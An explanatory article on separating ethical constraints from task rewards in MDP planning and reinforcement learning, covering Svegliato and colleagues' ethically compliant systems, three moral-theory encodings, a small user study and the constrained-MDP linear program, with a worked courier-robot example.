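# Separating ethical constraints from task objectives in planning and reinforcement learning

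## Decision problems, rewards and moral constraints

Machine ethics is the branch of artificial intelligence research that studies how machines should behave towards people, and how to build machines that behave that way. Much of it concerns systems that make a sequence of decisions. A self-driving car, for example, picks a road, then a speed, then another road, and each choice changes what it can do next. Engineers usually define a numerical reward for progress on the task, and an algorithm looks for the behaviour that earns the most reward. In driving or delivery, this reward favours speed, so engineers have to make some provision for slowing down beside a school. They can rewrite the reward to cover ethics as well as the task, or leave the reward alone and restrict the behaviour that the algorithm may choose from.

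In an invented example, a courier robot chooses one of three routes to carry a parcel across a town. A *violation* is one event that breaks a stated ethical requirement, such as passing too close to a pedestrian.

| Route | Task value | Expected violations per delivery |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.5 |
| B | 8 | 0.1 |
| C | 5 | 0 |

An expectation of 0.5 means an average of one violation for every two deliveries. The task value comes from the *task reward*, which scores the delivery and has no ethical content. A robot that maximises task value ignores the right-hand column and takes route A, because 10 is more than 8 or 5. Mixing the routes at random would not help, since the expected value would be an average of the three values and could not exceed 10.

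### Planning and learning

The usual model for repeated choice under uncertainty is the Markov decision process (MDP). *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making* (Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein, 2021) defines an MDP as having a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a function $T(s,a,s')$ for the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, a reward $R(s,a,s')$ for that step, and a probability distribution over starting states. For the courier, a state might record the street it is on and how crowded the street is. "Markov" means that the probability of the next state depends only on the current state and action.

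A *policy*, written $\pi$, says which action to take in each state, or with what probability to take it. Its *value* $V^\pi(s)$ is the total reward it can expect to collect from state $s$ onwards, with later rewards counting for less. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, sets how much less: at $\gamma = 0.9$ a reward of 10 counts as 10 now, 9 after one step and 8.1 after two. Discounting also keeps the total finite when the process has no end. The best achievable value satisfies the Bellman optimality equation:

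$$V^*(s) = \max_{a} \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\,\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V^*(s')\big]$$

In words, the value of a state is the immediate reward for taking the best action there, plus the discounted expected value of the next state. Each route in the courier table represents a whole policy, and its task value is the value of that policy at the start of the delivery.

A planner knows $T$ and $R$ and can work out a policy before the machine moves. In reinforcement learning, the machine has to find a policy by trial and error. Abel, MacGlashan and Littman (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning As a Framework for Ethical Decision Making*, list what such a learner starts with: the states, the actions, the discount factor, an initial state and sometimes the reward function. It learns the transition probabilities by acting. This matters for ethics because an engineer can inspect a planner's policy in advance,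 whereas a courier that learns from experience that route A leads to violations has already committed some, unless it learned in simulation.

A *multi-objective* MDP replaces the single reward with a list of numbers, one per objective, so the value of a policy is also a list. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that such lists can only be partially ordered. Route A does better than route B on the task but worse on violations, so neither is better overall until someone specifies how the objectives compare. A *utility function* does this by turning the list into one number, most simply by a weighted sum. Deschamps, Chaput and Matignon (2024) give an example in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning* of a car approaching a speed bump with a passenger who has a bad back and is in no hurry. The passenger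 weights speed at 0.1, cost saving at 0.5 and comfort at 0.4. Braking scores −0.4, 0.4 and 2.1 on these objectives, for a weighted sum of 1. Accelerating scores 5, −0.2 and −1, for a weighted sum of 0, so the car brakes.

Belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents come from an older, symbolic tradition and need no numerical reward. The three terms name data structures in a program and don't imply that it has a mind. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (Agiollo and Omicini, 2025) explains that beliefs are the agent's stored picture of the world, which may be partial or wrong. Desires are the states it aims to bring about, and they may conflict with one another. Intentions are the desires it has adopted for active pursuit, and these must be consistent. On each cycle, the program updates its beliefs from its sensors, generates desires, keeps the achievable ones as intentions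 and runs plans that serve them. In most implementations, a programmer has written the plans beforehand. According to *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025), the agent keeps an intention while the conditions for it last and reconsiders when they change. For example, a BDI courier might believe that the square is crowded, desire that the parcel arrive, and intend to take route B.

### Three places to put the ethics

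The moral theory partly determines what the engineer has to add. In consequentialist theories, only an action's outcomes determine whether it is right. The best known of these is utilitarianism, which aims for the greatest happiness and well-being for all. In deontological theories, the action itself must conform to principles or rules. Virtue theories are concerned with motivation and character, and Svegliato and colleagues' test is whether a virtuous person, acting in character, would do the same in a similar situation. Deschamps and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning, which maximises a sum of future rewards, is naturally compatible with several branches of consequentialism. A flat prohibition is harder to fit into a sum, because a large enough gain can outweigh any finite penalty.

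In *blending*, the engineer attaches a penalty to each ethical violation, adds it to the task reward and runs the usual algorithm. The courier's behaviour then depends on how large the penalty is relative to task value. The engineer need not guess the penalty, since ethical embedding is a technique for finding a weight on the moral reward at which every optimal policy puts ethics first.

*Constraining* leaves the task reward unchanged and restricts the set of policies. Svegliato and colleagues define an ethically compliant autonomous system as one that maximises task value among the policies that pass a stated moral test. The test applies to the whole policy, including what may happen many steps later, and for some tests a linear program finds the best policy that passes. The engineer has to set a limit on violations, but does not have to decide how many deliveries a violation is worth.

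*Filtering* acts later still, on the options that a working system proposes. In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) describe a "governor" in which a "consequence engine" predicts the likely outcomes of the available actions and a safety and ethics logic then selects among them. Explicit rules also suit formal verification, in which a program checks them against every run of a model. Svegliato and colleagues object that ethical governors are myopic, since they rule only on the immediate reaction at each time step. A courier that checks one turn at a time could approve every street on the way to a packed square where every exit breaks a rule. How much this matters depends on what the filter examines, since a filter on plans can look further ahead than a filter on single actions. In *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, Dennis, Fisher and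 colleagues give the agent controlling an unmanned aircraft a way to compare possible plans and carry out the most ethical one.

### The case against editing the reward

Svegliato and colleagues give two reasons for keeping ethics out of the reward. First, decision-making models are so complicated that a small change to the objective can unpredictably cause a large change in behaviour. An engineer who raises a penalty slightly may get no change or a completely different route. Second, task and ethics may have no common unit. A single reward still converts minutes into harms at some rate, even if nobody chose that rate deliberately, and the rate remains implicit in the model.

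They tested this in practice with seven planning and robotics experts who knew MDPs but had no background in ethics. Each expert programmed a self-driving car to reach an office under the same moral requirements. The car could never drive fast in heavy pedestrian traffic. It could drive fast in light traffic, or at normal speed in heavy traffic, at most once in expectation. In one task the experts had to enforce these requirements by editing the reward. In the other they left the reward alone and filled in a separate ethical context, with duties, penalties for neglecting them and a tolerance. Every policy built with the ethical context was the fastest available within the limit, with exactly one violation. Most of the reward-edited policies failed, either by driving faster than the requirements allowed or by wasting time through excessive caution. Editing the reward also took longer, an average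 of 45 minutes compared with 24.

The sample is tiny, and the researchers were testing their own method. The requirement was also a limit on an expected count, which a tolerance expresses directly and a penalty can reach only by trial and adjustment. So the study is decent evidence for the first reason, unpredictability, but provides little evidence about the second. The separate context removes the exchange rate between journey time and the driving duties, but someone still had to set the penalties for careless driving and for needlessly slow driving on one scale.

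Hayes and colleagues reach a similar position from general engineering practice rather than ethics. In their view, tuning one reward until the behaviour looks acceptable is a half-blind search that may stop far from the best solution. It also leaves engineers to make decisions that belong to others, such as a government balancing flood risk against irrigation. And it makes mistakes hard to explain. If a robot breaks a vase, a single-reward agent can report only that swerving would have lowered its value by 3.451. An agent with separate objectives could report that swerving would have saved the vase but raised the chance of bumping into the dog by 0.5%, which gives people a specific trade-off to dispute. Hayes and colleagues add that some preferences cannot be reduced to a sum of rewards, that people change their minds, and that many people may find it unacceptable to add moral factors to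 economic ones. They acknowledge that other researchers think a single numerical reward is always enough.

Knoks and Slavkovik (2026) raise a more philosophical objection in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*. They argue that morality and self-interest are separate domains with separate standards, so a learner needs a distinct moral reward function before anyone can call its behaviour morally right or wrong. They apply this to a Pac-Man agent that Noothigattu and colleagues trained to avoid eating ghosts. Its learned reward mixed points for play with what looked like moral penalties, and measured neither good play nor good conduct. The objection concerns what "moral" can mean for a machine, so an engineer who only wants the ghosts left alone could ignore it, unless they also had to show afterwards that the behaviour met a moral standard.

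### The case for a single ethical utility

By contrast, Abel and colleagues hold that reinforcement learning is general enough to describe an ideal ethical agent, one that maximises a single "true" ethical utility function. Their main complaint is that rule-based systems cannot reason about conditions nobody encoded in advance or act sensibly while unsure which rules are correct. Even MedEthEx, a medical advice system that learns from example cases which duties take priority over others, needs people to supply the duties first.

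Their agent does not know the true utility at first. They model this as a *partially observable* MDP, in which part of the state is hidden and the agent chooses based on everything it has observed so far. The ethical utility is part of the hidden state, and the agent learns about it as it learns about anything else. They illustrate this with "Cake or Death", a puzzle by Armstrong. An agent believes that either baking cakes or killing people is ethical, with equal probability. It can bake a cake for one person, which is worth 1 if baking is ethical, or kill three people, which is worth 3 if killing is ethical. The wrong choice scores 0. It can also ask a companion who knows which is ethical, and then act on the answer.

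- Baking at once has an expected utility of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5.
- Killing at once has 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 3 = 1.5.
- Asking first has 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.

So the best policy is to ask. Armstrong had found that if an agent's objective is a blend of the candidate utilities that shifts as it learns, the agent may foresee the shift and avoid the information that would cause it. Abel and colleagues remove that incentive by keeping the objective fixed and letting only the beliefs change.

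The result is fragile because the calculated value of asking leaves out discounting. If the reward that follows the answer arrives one step later, asking is worth $2\gamma$, which beats killing immediately only if $\gamma$ is above 0.75. Their second dilemma has a similar weakness. A robot must fetch an object from a room that may be on fire, without knowing whether its owner cares more about the object or the robot, and asking carries a penalty of 0.5. They conclude that the robot should ask if there is a fire. But on their published values, if the robot considers both preferences equally likely, asking is worth at most 5.6, while taking the long way round without asking is worth 5.7. Asking is better only if the robot is more than about 63% confident that the owner prefers the object. In both dilemmas, the loss from finding out what is right is counted in the same total as the value of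 doing right, and can outweigh it.

Knoks and Slavkovik credit the proposal with having a dedicated moral reward, which makes moral language applicable to the agent. But they argue that if killing really is ethical in the puzzle, killing at once is just as moral as asking and then killing. The "sensible" policy is then only one of several morally optimal ones, and they regard its being moral as incidental. This criticism seems too harsh, because an agent that does not know which act is right needs some rule for choosing, and maximizing expected moral value is a respectable candidate. Their objection that the moral theory behind the example is very odd is stronger, since the theory makes killing three people right in one of the two possible worlds.

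Another weakness they list is that the agent's sole goal is to act morally. A courier agent, for example, also has to deliver parcels. Its designer could include deliveries in the ethical utility, but that would reintroduce the exchange rate between journey time and violations that Svegliato and colleagues wanted to avoid. Otherwise, the designer has to give the task a separate reward.

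## Writing a moral theory as a test on policies

Formally, Svegliato and colleagues define an ethically compliant autonomous system as a triple, $\langle D, E, \rho \rangle$:

- The *decision-making model* $D$ describes the task. In their work it is an MDP with a task reward and no moral content.
- The *ethical context* $E$ holds the information that the moral test needs, such as a list of states the system must not enter.
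- The *moral principle* $\rho$ (rho) is a function that takes a whole policy and labels it moral or immoral.

In these terms, the system's objective is:

$$\underset{\pi \in \Pi}{\text{maximise}} \; V^\pi \quad \text{subject to} \quad \rho(\pi)$$

Here $\Pi$ is the set of all policies. Suppose that under the courier's moral principle, a policy is moral if it averages at most 0.1 violations per delivery. Route A fails, routes B and C pass, and the robot takes B because 8 is more than 5.

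Sometimes no policy passes. Svegliato and colleagues call such a system *unrealizable* and advise the developer to reconsider its moral implications before changing the model or relaxing the context. This visible failure is an advantage over blending, which returns a policy however badly the penalties fit the problem.

Under this definition, $\rho$ can be any function that sorts policies into two groups, so a rule against left turns would count as a moral principle. Whoever writes the principle and the context has to supply the moral content. *Macro Ethics Principles for Responsible AI Systems* (2022) describes the general idea behind this step. Principles from normative ethics imply propositions that must be true of a plan for it to be ethical, and the hard part is finding the right propositions.

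*An Integrated Approach to Moral Autonomous Systems* (Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein, 2020) presents an earlier version of the triple, in which an engineer chooses the model of the task and an ethicist chooses the form of the ethical context. In the 2021 version, a "developer" chooses both.

### The driving problem

The 2021 work includes three encodings, named after divine command theory, prima facie duties and virtue ethics. Svegliato and colleagues tried all three on a simulated self-driving car that has to cross a city as fast as possible. The speed limit is 25 miles per hour on city streets, 45 on county roads and 75 on highways. At each location the car turns onto a road, and only then observes whether pedestrian traffic is light (probability 0.8) or heavy (0.2). It then picks a low speed (10 below the limit), a normal speed (at the limit) or a high speed (10 above). The task reward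 counts only time: 5 seconds for a turn, 2 seconds for every 10 miles per hour of acceleration, and the road's length divided by the car's speed. With no ethical framework, the car takes the shortest route at high speed throughout.

The table shows how each encoding treats the six combinations of speed and pedestrian traffic.

| Speed, traffic | Divine command theory | Prima facie duties | Virtue ethics (cautious exemplars) |
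|---|---|---|---|
| Low, light | allowed | neglects smooth operation | no example |
| Low, heavy | allowed | neglects nothing | example |
| Normal, light | allowed | neglects nothing | example |
| Normal, heavy | forbidden as inconsiderate | neglects careful operation | no example |
| High, light | forbidden as hazardous | neglects careful operation | no example |
| High, heavy | forbidden as hazardous | neglects careful operation | no example |

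The columns are the same except for driving slowly in light traffic, which a car meant to arrive quickly would avoid anyway. The encodings differ mainly in how they use this information.

### Divine command theory as a set of forbidden states

According to divine command theory, the morality of an action depends on whether a divine being commands or forbids it. The ethical context in this encoding is a set $F$ of forbidden states. A policy is moral if none of the actions it selects has any chance of leading into one of them:

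$$\rho_F(\pi) = \bigwedge_{s \in S,\, f \in F} \big( T(s, \pi(s), f) = 0 \big)$$

The large wedge means "and", so the condition must hold for every state $s$ and every forbidden state $f$. The developer can forbid the hazardous states alone or the inconsiderate ones as well. If both are forbidden, the car still takes the shortest route, but it drives at normal speed in light traffic and at low speed in heavy traffic.

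This encoding keeps the theory's absolutism, so no saving of time can justify entering a forbidden state. The test is very demanding in a world with any randomness, because it rules out every policy that has any chance of entering such a state. In the 2020 demonstration, a robot moved around a library with a small chance of slipping sideways at each step. Under the forbidden-state test, that robot could never move alongside a forbidden square, however unlikely the slip. Similarly, if passing too close to a pedestrian is a forbidden state, the courier must take route C, because the test rules out both route A, which averages 0.5 violations, and route B, which averages only 0.1.

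Taken literally, the formula is even stricter, because it also covers states that the policy never reaches. If every action in one part of the city carried a risk of entering a forbidden state, no policy could pass, even one that never entered that part. Svegliato and colleagues give the solver a looser constraint, which applies only to states that the policy reaches.

For a believer, a forbidden act is wrong because of the commander's authority, but the encoding doesn't include a commander. The developer supplies the set $F$. In an example on npm's *morality*, the public page for the team's code library, a programmer creates a `DivineCommandTheory` object from the numbers 0, 4 and 10, which identify squares on a grid. The example gives no reason to avoid those squares.

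The encoding also replaces actions with states. Theft would matter only if the state recorded that a theft had taken place, and a command to help someone in need would have to become a ban on states in which the help never came. *Toward equipping Artificial Moral Agents with multiple ethical theories* (2020) stays closer to the religious source by encoding commandments, each of which marks a kind of action as good or bad. It still merges the first four commandments into "blasphemy is wrong" and omits the last one because it prohibits a desire rather than an action.

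Svegliato and colleagues compare their test to earlier planning research on dead ends, which are states from which a system can no longer reach its goal. That comparison seems right. The encoding is a useful safety constraint, but a developer with no view about divine commands could adopt it unchanged.

### Prima facie duties as a limit on penalties

The philosopher W. D. Ross set out the theory of prima facie duties in 1930. He held that people have several basic duties, such as keeping promises and not harming others, and that each one binds unless a weightier duty conflicts with it. He thought no formula could settle such conflicts, so people have to judge in each case which duty is weightier.

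The ethical context for this encoding has three parts: a set of duties $\Delta$, a function $\varphi$ that gives the penalty for neglecting a duty $\delta$ in a particular state, and a tolerance $\tau$. A policy is moral if its expected total penalty is within the tolerance:

$$\rho_\Delta(\pi) = \sum_{s \in S} d(s)\, J^\pi(s) \le \tau$$

$$J^\pi(s) = \sum_{s' \in S} T(s, \pi(s), s') \Big[ \sum_{\delta \in \Delta_{s'}} \varphi(\delta, s') + J^\pi(s') \Big]$$

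In the first line, $d(s)$ is the probability of starting in state $s$. In the second, $J^\pi(s)$ is the expected total penalty from state $s$ onwards, and $\Delta_{s'}$ is the set of duties that the system neglects in the next state. $J^\pi$ is calculated like the value of a policy, with penalties in place of rewards.

The car has a duty of smooth operation, with a low penalty for neglect, and a duty of careful operation, with a high one. Suppose the penalty for driving at normal speed in heavy traffic is 5. If the car drives at normal speed whatever the traffic, each road adds 0.2 × 5 = 1 to the expected penalty, so a tolerance of 9 would cover nine such roads. The formula has no discount factor, so neglecting a duty at the end of the journey counts as much as neglecting it at the start. The solver's version does discount, so it gives less weight to late neglect.

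This encoding preserves much of Ross's theory. It has several duties of different weights, none of them absolute. A neglected duty adds to the total even when the policy passes, which fits Ross's view that an overridden duty keeps some of its force.

The encoding lacks Ross's account of when neglect is justified. For Ross, a person may break a promise if a weightier duty requires it, such as rescuing someone. The encoding permits neglect even when no weightier duty requires it, as long as the total stays within $\tau$. In the simulations with the largest tolerance, the car drove on the first road at normal speed in heavy traffic and sometimes at high speed in light traffic. No competing duty called for the extra speed. The planner chose it because it saved time and kept the total neglect within the tolerance.

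The two driving duties never conflict. As the table shows, the car can always satisfy both by driving at normal speed in light traffic and at low speed in heavy traffic. The domain therefore cannot test how well the encoding would handle the dilemmas that Ross's theory is meant to address, because it contains none.

Some symbolic systems come closer to Ross on this point. *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* (2020) describes how MedEthEx and the medication-reminder system EthEl learn from examples a relation called "supersedes", which specifies the preferable of two actions in a dilemma. This relation is still a rule rather than Ross's case-by-case judgement, but it at least concerns conflicts between duties, whereas a sum of penalties treats enough small failings as equivalent to one grave failing.

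One practical problem with the encoding is that the tolerance limits an average over runs. An expected penalty of 1 could mean a penalty of 1 on every journey, or a penalty of 10 on one journey in ten. Nashed, Svegliato and Blodgett (2023), in *Fairness and Sequential Decision Making*, acknowledge that constraints on expected behaviour may leave individual decisions without a guarantee. The forbidden-state test avoids this problem because it rules out each bad transition separately.

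The other problem is that the list of duties determines whose interests count, usually implicitly. In *Ethically Compliant Planning within Moral Communities*, Nashed, Svegliato and Zilberstein give the example of a duty to stay in lane, which protects motorists but may not reflect the preferences of cyclists, pedestrians or construction workers. They propose modeling the affected parties explicitly, which requires different encodings.

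### Virtue ethics as a set of examples

For virtue ethics, the context is a set $M$ of *moral trajectories*. Each trajectory is a record of the states that a moral exemplar passed through and the actions the exemplar took there. A policy is moral if every action it selects appears in some trajectory in the same state:

$$\rho_M(\pi) = \bigwedge_{s \in S} \alpha(s, \pi(s))$$

$$\alpha(s,a) = \exists\, m \in M,\; 0 \le i \le \ell \;\big( s = m(s_i) \wedge a = m(a_i) \big)$$

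The alignment function $\alpha(s,a)$ is true if some trajectory $m$, of length $\ell$, contains a step $i$ at which the exemplar was in state $s$ and took action $a$. Like the forbidden-state formula, this one covers all states, but the solver's version applies only to states the policy visits.

The car can draw on two kinds of trajectory. Cautious trajectories show normal speed in light traffic and low speed in heavy traffic. Proactive trajectories avoid highways and two places crowded with students, the School and the College. When the context includes both kinds, the car changes its route as well as its speed. On the journey that Svegliato and colleagues illustrate, it takes five roads to the office instead of three.

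Exemplars have a respectable place in virtue ethics. *Have a break from making decisions, have a MARS* (2021) summarises Aristotle's view that practical wisdom comes through habit and practice, ideally guided by how a wise person would act. Learning to drive by watching a good driver fits this view quite well. Demonstration is also useful when good behaviour is easier to show than to describe.

But Aristotle's learner is supposed to develop a good character, while the encoding keeps only the exemplar's actions. *The Virtuous Machine* (2018), which argues for building machines on the model of virtue ethics, puts the actor's character dispositions, rather than her judgements and actions, at the centre of the theory. This difference matters when circumstances change, because Svegliato and colleagues describe the theory in terms of what a virtuous person would do in a *similar* situation, but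 their formula requires the same state. Every action therefore fails the test in a state that no exemplar visited, even though a virtuous person would still have some idea of what to do there.

The test also leaves out the exemplar's reasons for acting. If a human courier carrying urgent blood supplies cuts through a school playground, and the state doesn't record what the courier is carrying, a robot delivering shoes will pass the test when it takes the same shortcut. Because the test checks each state-action pair separately, a policy can also pass by joining the beginning of one trajectory to the end of another, producing a journey that no exemplar made.

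The test also does not count violations. If the exemplar takes route B, the courier robot may take it too, with the same expected 0.1 violations per delivery.

In the driving domain, Svegliato and colleagues specified the exemplars' trajectories with rules about speed and traffic rather than by observing people. Practically the same rules define the cautious trajectories and the forbidden states. As expected, the car lost exactly the same share of task value under the cautious trajectories as under the full set of forbidden states on all three test journeys. Although virtue ethics and divine command theory differ in philosophy, their encodings in this experiment were two ways of specifying the same rule.

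### What the names promise

Svegliato and colleagues present their encodings as simplified examples that make a theory tractable but "may not capture all nuances" of it, and they encourage others to write richer ones. In later work on moral communities, Nashed and colleagues describe a moral principle as "based roughly on an ethical theory" and consider approximations acceptable if developers clearly communicate the shortcomings and assumptions.

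Svegliato and colleagues overstate the result when they describe the resulting behaviour as "guaranteed to comply with the constraints of the ethical theory". The guarantee covers the forbidden states, penalties or trajectories that the developer supplied, and it holds only as far as the model of the world is accurate. If the car's model underestimates how often pedestrian traffic is heavy, a policy that meets its tolerance in the model can exceed it on the road. They warn in their ethics statement that defining such a system does not guarantee perfect compliance in the real world.

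They also recommend that a car's user manual disclose what its ethical framework covers, for example that it considers pedestrians but not wildlife. An owner would learn far more from a list of the forbidden states than from a statement that the car follows divine command theory. For stakeholders who disagree, they suggest joining several moral principles with "and", so that a policy has to pass all of them. This would give each party a veto, but there might be no policy that passes. It is unknown whether any of this works outside a simulator. In 2023, Nashed and colleagues were not aware of any ethical decision-making system operating in the real world.

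### What seven experts can show

In the user study, the seven experts filled in a duties context as the ethical context. They worked faster and more accurately this way than by editing the reward.

The study's design strengthens this result. Every expert did both tasks, in random order, so differences in skill between people cannot explain it. Svegliato and colleagues also supplied the same finished model of the city for both tasks. The reward-edited policies failed in both directions, so no single piece of advice could have corrected them all. This fits the later observation by Nashed and colleagues that there is no theory of how to write a reward that will produce a particular behaviour in an arbitrary MDP.

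This evidence is weak, however. Svegliato and colleagues report neither the spread of the times nor a significance test. An average gap of 21 minutes across seven people adds up to 147 minutes, and one or two experts who got badly stuck could account for most of it. They measure accuracy by counting failed policies, but one expert's reward function produces a policy for every starting point in the city, so the number of experts who failed matters more. If five of the seven had failed only when editing the reward, and none only when writing the context, a split that one-sided would occur by chance about once in 16 studies even if the two methods were equally prone to error. If all seven had failed only when editing the reward, it would be once in 64.

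The duties encoding also didn't quite fit one of the requirements. The experts had to ensure that the car *never* drove at high speed in heavy traffic, but a finite penalty within a tolerance cannot express "never". With a penalty of 1,000 and a tolerance of 1, a policy could still do it once in a thousand journeys. In practice, a large enough penalty uses up so much of the tolerance that the planner avoids the behavior, and none of the experts' policies broke the rule. But the experts still had to choose a number large enough to discourage the behavior, as they did when they edited the reward. A set of forbidden states would have expressed the requirement exactly.

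The study is reasonable evidence that specialists can transcribe a precise driving rule into a duties context quickly and correctly. It didn't test the step from a moral theory to a rule, where the encodings lose most of their philosophical content. The experts received the moral requirements ready-made and didn't have to decide what duties a car has or how much neglect is tolerable. They also used only the duties encoding, so it is still unclear how easily developers could list forbidden states or collect exemplary journeys.

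## Computing the best policy that passes the test

Even a small planning problem has too many policies to test one by one. A problem with 100 states and 4 actions in each has $4^{100}$ ways to choose an action for every state, more than $10^{60}$. Svegliato and colleagues avoid this search by writing the planner's task as a *linear program*, an optimisation problem whose objective and conditions use only weighted sums of the unknowns. Standard software can solve very large linear programs.

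The natural unknowns would be the policy's action probabilities, but the value of a policy is not a weighted sum of those. The chance that the courier turns into a crowded square and then hurries across it is a product of two choices, so a change to the first alters how much the second matters. The program uses *occupancy measures* instead. The occupancy measure $\mu(s,a)$ is the expected discounted number of times that a policy takes action $a$ in state $s$:

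$$\mu(s,a) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \Pr(s_t = s,\, a_t = a)$$

If the courier is certain to cross the square exactly once, two steps after setting out, then crossing has an occupancy of 0.81 at $\gamma = 0.9$. The policy's value at the start is the sum of $\mu(s,a)\,r(s,a)$ over all states and actions, where $r(s,a)$ is the average reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$.

### Deriving the linear program

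The Bellman equation makes the optimal value of a state equal to the best that any action there can achieve. It follows that the optimal values are the smallest numbers $V(s)$ that satisfy

$$V(s) \ge r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\,V(s') \quad \text{for every } s \text{ and } a.$$

A planner can find them by minimising $\sum_s d(s)V(s)$ under these conditions, where $d(s)$ is the probability of starting in state $s$. This linear program has a *dual*, a second program with one unknown for each condition in the first. To derive it, multiply the shortfall in each condition by an unknown $\mu(s,a) \ge 0$ and add the results to the objective:

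$$\sum_s d(s)V(s) + \sum_{s,a} \mu(s,a)\Big[r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')V(s') - V(s)\Big]$$

The numbers $V$ are free to take any value, so this expression has no minimum unless the terms that multiply each $V(s')$ cancel. Requiring them to cancel gives the *flow constraint*, and only the rewards remain in the objective:

$$\max_{\mu \ge 0} \sum_{s,a} \mu(s,a)\,r(s,a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{a'} \mu(s',a') = d(s') + \gamma \sum_{s,a} T(s,a,s')\,\mu(s,a) \;\; \text{for every } s'$$

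The left side of the flow constraint is the discounted number of visits to state $s'$. Every visit is either the start of a run or an arrival from the previous step, so the right side adds the probability of starting in $s'$ to the discounted number of arrivals. The occupancies of all states sum to $1/(1-\gamma)$, or 10 when $\gamma = 0.9$. Any non-negative numbers $\mu(s,a)$ that satisfy the flow constraint describe a policy, which takes action $a$ in state $s$ with probability $\mu(s,a)$ divided by the total occupancy of $s$.

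### Adding the moral test

Each of the three encodings from the previous section becomes an extra condition on $\mu$. The last column gives the values of Svegliato and colleagues' formulas for an invented problem with 100 states, 4 actions, 10 forbidden states, 2 duties, and 5 exemplary trajectories of up to 20 steps.

| Encoding | Added condition | Most operations needed | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
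| Forbidden states | $T(s,a,f)\,\mu(s,a) = 0$ for every $s$, $a$ and $f$ | $2\lvert S\rvert\lvert A\rvert\lvert F\rvert$ | 8,000 |
| Duties | $\sum_{s,a}\mu(s,a)\sum_{s'}T(s,a,s')\sum_{\delta\in\Delta_{s'}}\varphi(\delta,s') \le \tau$ | $3\lvert S\rvert^2\lvert A\rvert\lvert\Delta\rvert + 1$ | 240,001 |
| Exemplars | $\mu(s,a) \le [\alpha(s,a)]$ for every $s$ and $a$ | $\lvert S\rvert\lvert A\rvert(1 + 3L\lvert M\rvert)$ | 120,400 |

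The square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. The counts are upper limits on the work of checking one policy, and they don't measure how long the whole program takes to solve. The duty test needs the most operations because it checks every pair of states, but it adds only one condition to the program, while the forbidden states in the example add 4,000 conditions.

Those 4,000 conditions can be simplified. If an action has any chance of leading to a forbidden state, its occupancy must be zero, so we can delete it from the state where it would be taken. This leaves an ordinary MDP with fewer actions. The duty condition doesn't delete any actions, but sets a budget for the whole run.

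Svegliato and colleagues call a moral principle *linear* if its condition is a weighted sum of occupancies, as all three of these are. The simplex method, the classic algorithm for linear programs, can then find the best policy. They suggest that utilitarianism and Kantianism may require nonlinear principles, which need more general and usually slower methods. Even a rule that forbids a robot from choosing at random is nonlinear, because it requires $\mu(s,a)\,\mu(s,a') = 0$ for every pair of different actions, which is a condition on a product of two unknowns rather than a weighted sum.

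### The courier's program

The courier makes one choice, at the depot, so its occupancies are simply the probabilities $x_A$, $x_B$ and $x_C$ of taking each route. With a violation limit $L$ on the average over deliveries, the program is:

$$\max\; 10x_A + 8x_B + 5x_C \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_A + x_B + x_C = 1, \quad 0.5x_A + 0.1x_B \le L, \quad x_A, x_B, x_C \ge 0$$

- At a limit of 0, routes A and B must both have probability zero, so the robot takes C, for a value of 5.
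- At a limit of 0.1, it takes B, for a value of 8. It could use up the same allowance by taking A one time in five and C otherwise, but that would be worth only 6.
- At a limit of 0.3, it takes A half the time and B half the time. The average is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.3 violations, and the value is 9.

Mixing routes beats the best single route within the limit here, because A alone breaks the limit and B alone leaves two thirds of the allowance unused. Without a limit, mixing could never beat the best single route.

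An MDP with limits on expected totals is called a *constrained* MDP, and operations researchers had worked out the theory well before Svegliato and colleagues applied the same linear program to ethics. Altman's *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2021, first published in 1999) covers occupancy measures, the linear program and the number of randomisations an optimal policy needs. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* (1996) proves that, if any policy meets $M$ limits, some optimal policy uses at most $M$ more actions than a policy with no randomness. For a finite problem, this is because the linear program has an optimal solution at a corner of the permitted region, where there are no more non-zero unknowns than conditions (not counting the conditions that unknowns be non-negative). The flow constraint supplies one condition per state, and each limit adds one more. Every state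 the policy visits needs at least one action, so a single limit allows at most one extra action.

Svegliato and colleagues' self-driving car fits this result. In their illustrated journey, under the duty limit with the largest tolerance, the car mixes normal and high speed on the first road in light traffic. Everywhere else, its speed is fixed once it observes the traffic.

### What the coin toss means

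At a limit of 0.3, half of the courier's deliveries go by route A, which averages 0.5 violations. The policy passes because the limit applies to the average over runs, and every delivery has an expected 0.3 violations before the coin is tossed. After the toss, a delivery on route A has an expected 0.5 violations, which is the figure that matters to someone walking along that route.

The robot also had a good alternative in route B, with 0.1 violations. It commits three times as many to gain one more unit of task value. The planner will use the full limit of 0.3 whenever doing so makes the robot faster, even if the engineer meant that limit to be approached only in bad conditions.

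Instead of flipping a coin, the robot could alternate between the routes and get the same average. More generally, Denardo, Feinberg and Rothblum's *On Occupation Measures for Total-Reward MDPs* studies when a randomised policy can be "split", meaning that its occupancy measure is a weighted average of those of simpler policies. If it can, an operator could draw one fixed policy at the start of each run instead of having the robot randomise along the way, and the average effect on pedestrians would be the same.

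Rounding the mixture to a single route is riskier. In the proof sketch for their theorem on moral constraints, Svegliato and colleagues remove the randomness from a policy by choosing the action with the largest share of the occupancy in each state. At a limit of 0.4, the courier's best mixture is 75% A and 25% B. Rounding would send every parcel by route A, with 0.5 violations each, so the rounded policy fails the test that the mixture passed. An engineer who wants no randomness should impose that requirement during planning. The courier would then take route B at any limit from 0.1 up to, but not including, 0.5.

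### Gaps between the test and the program

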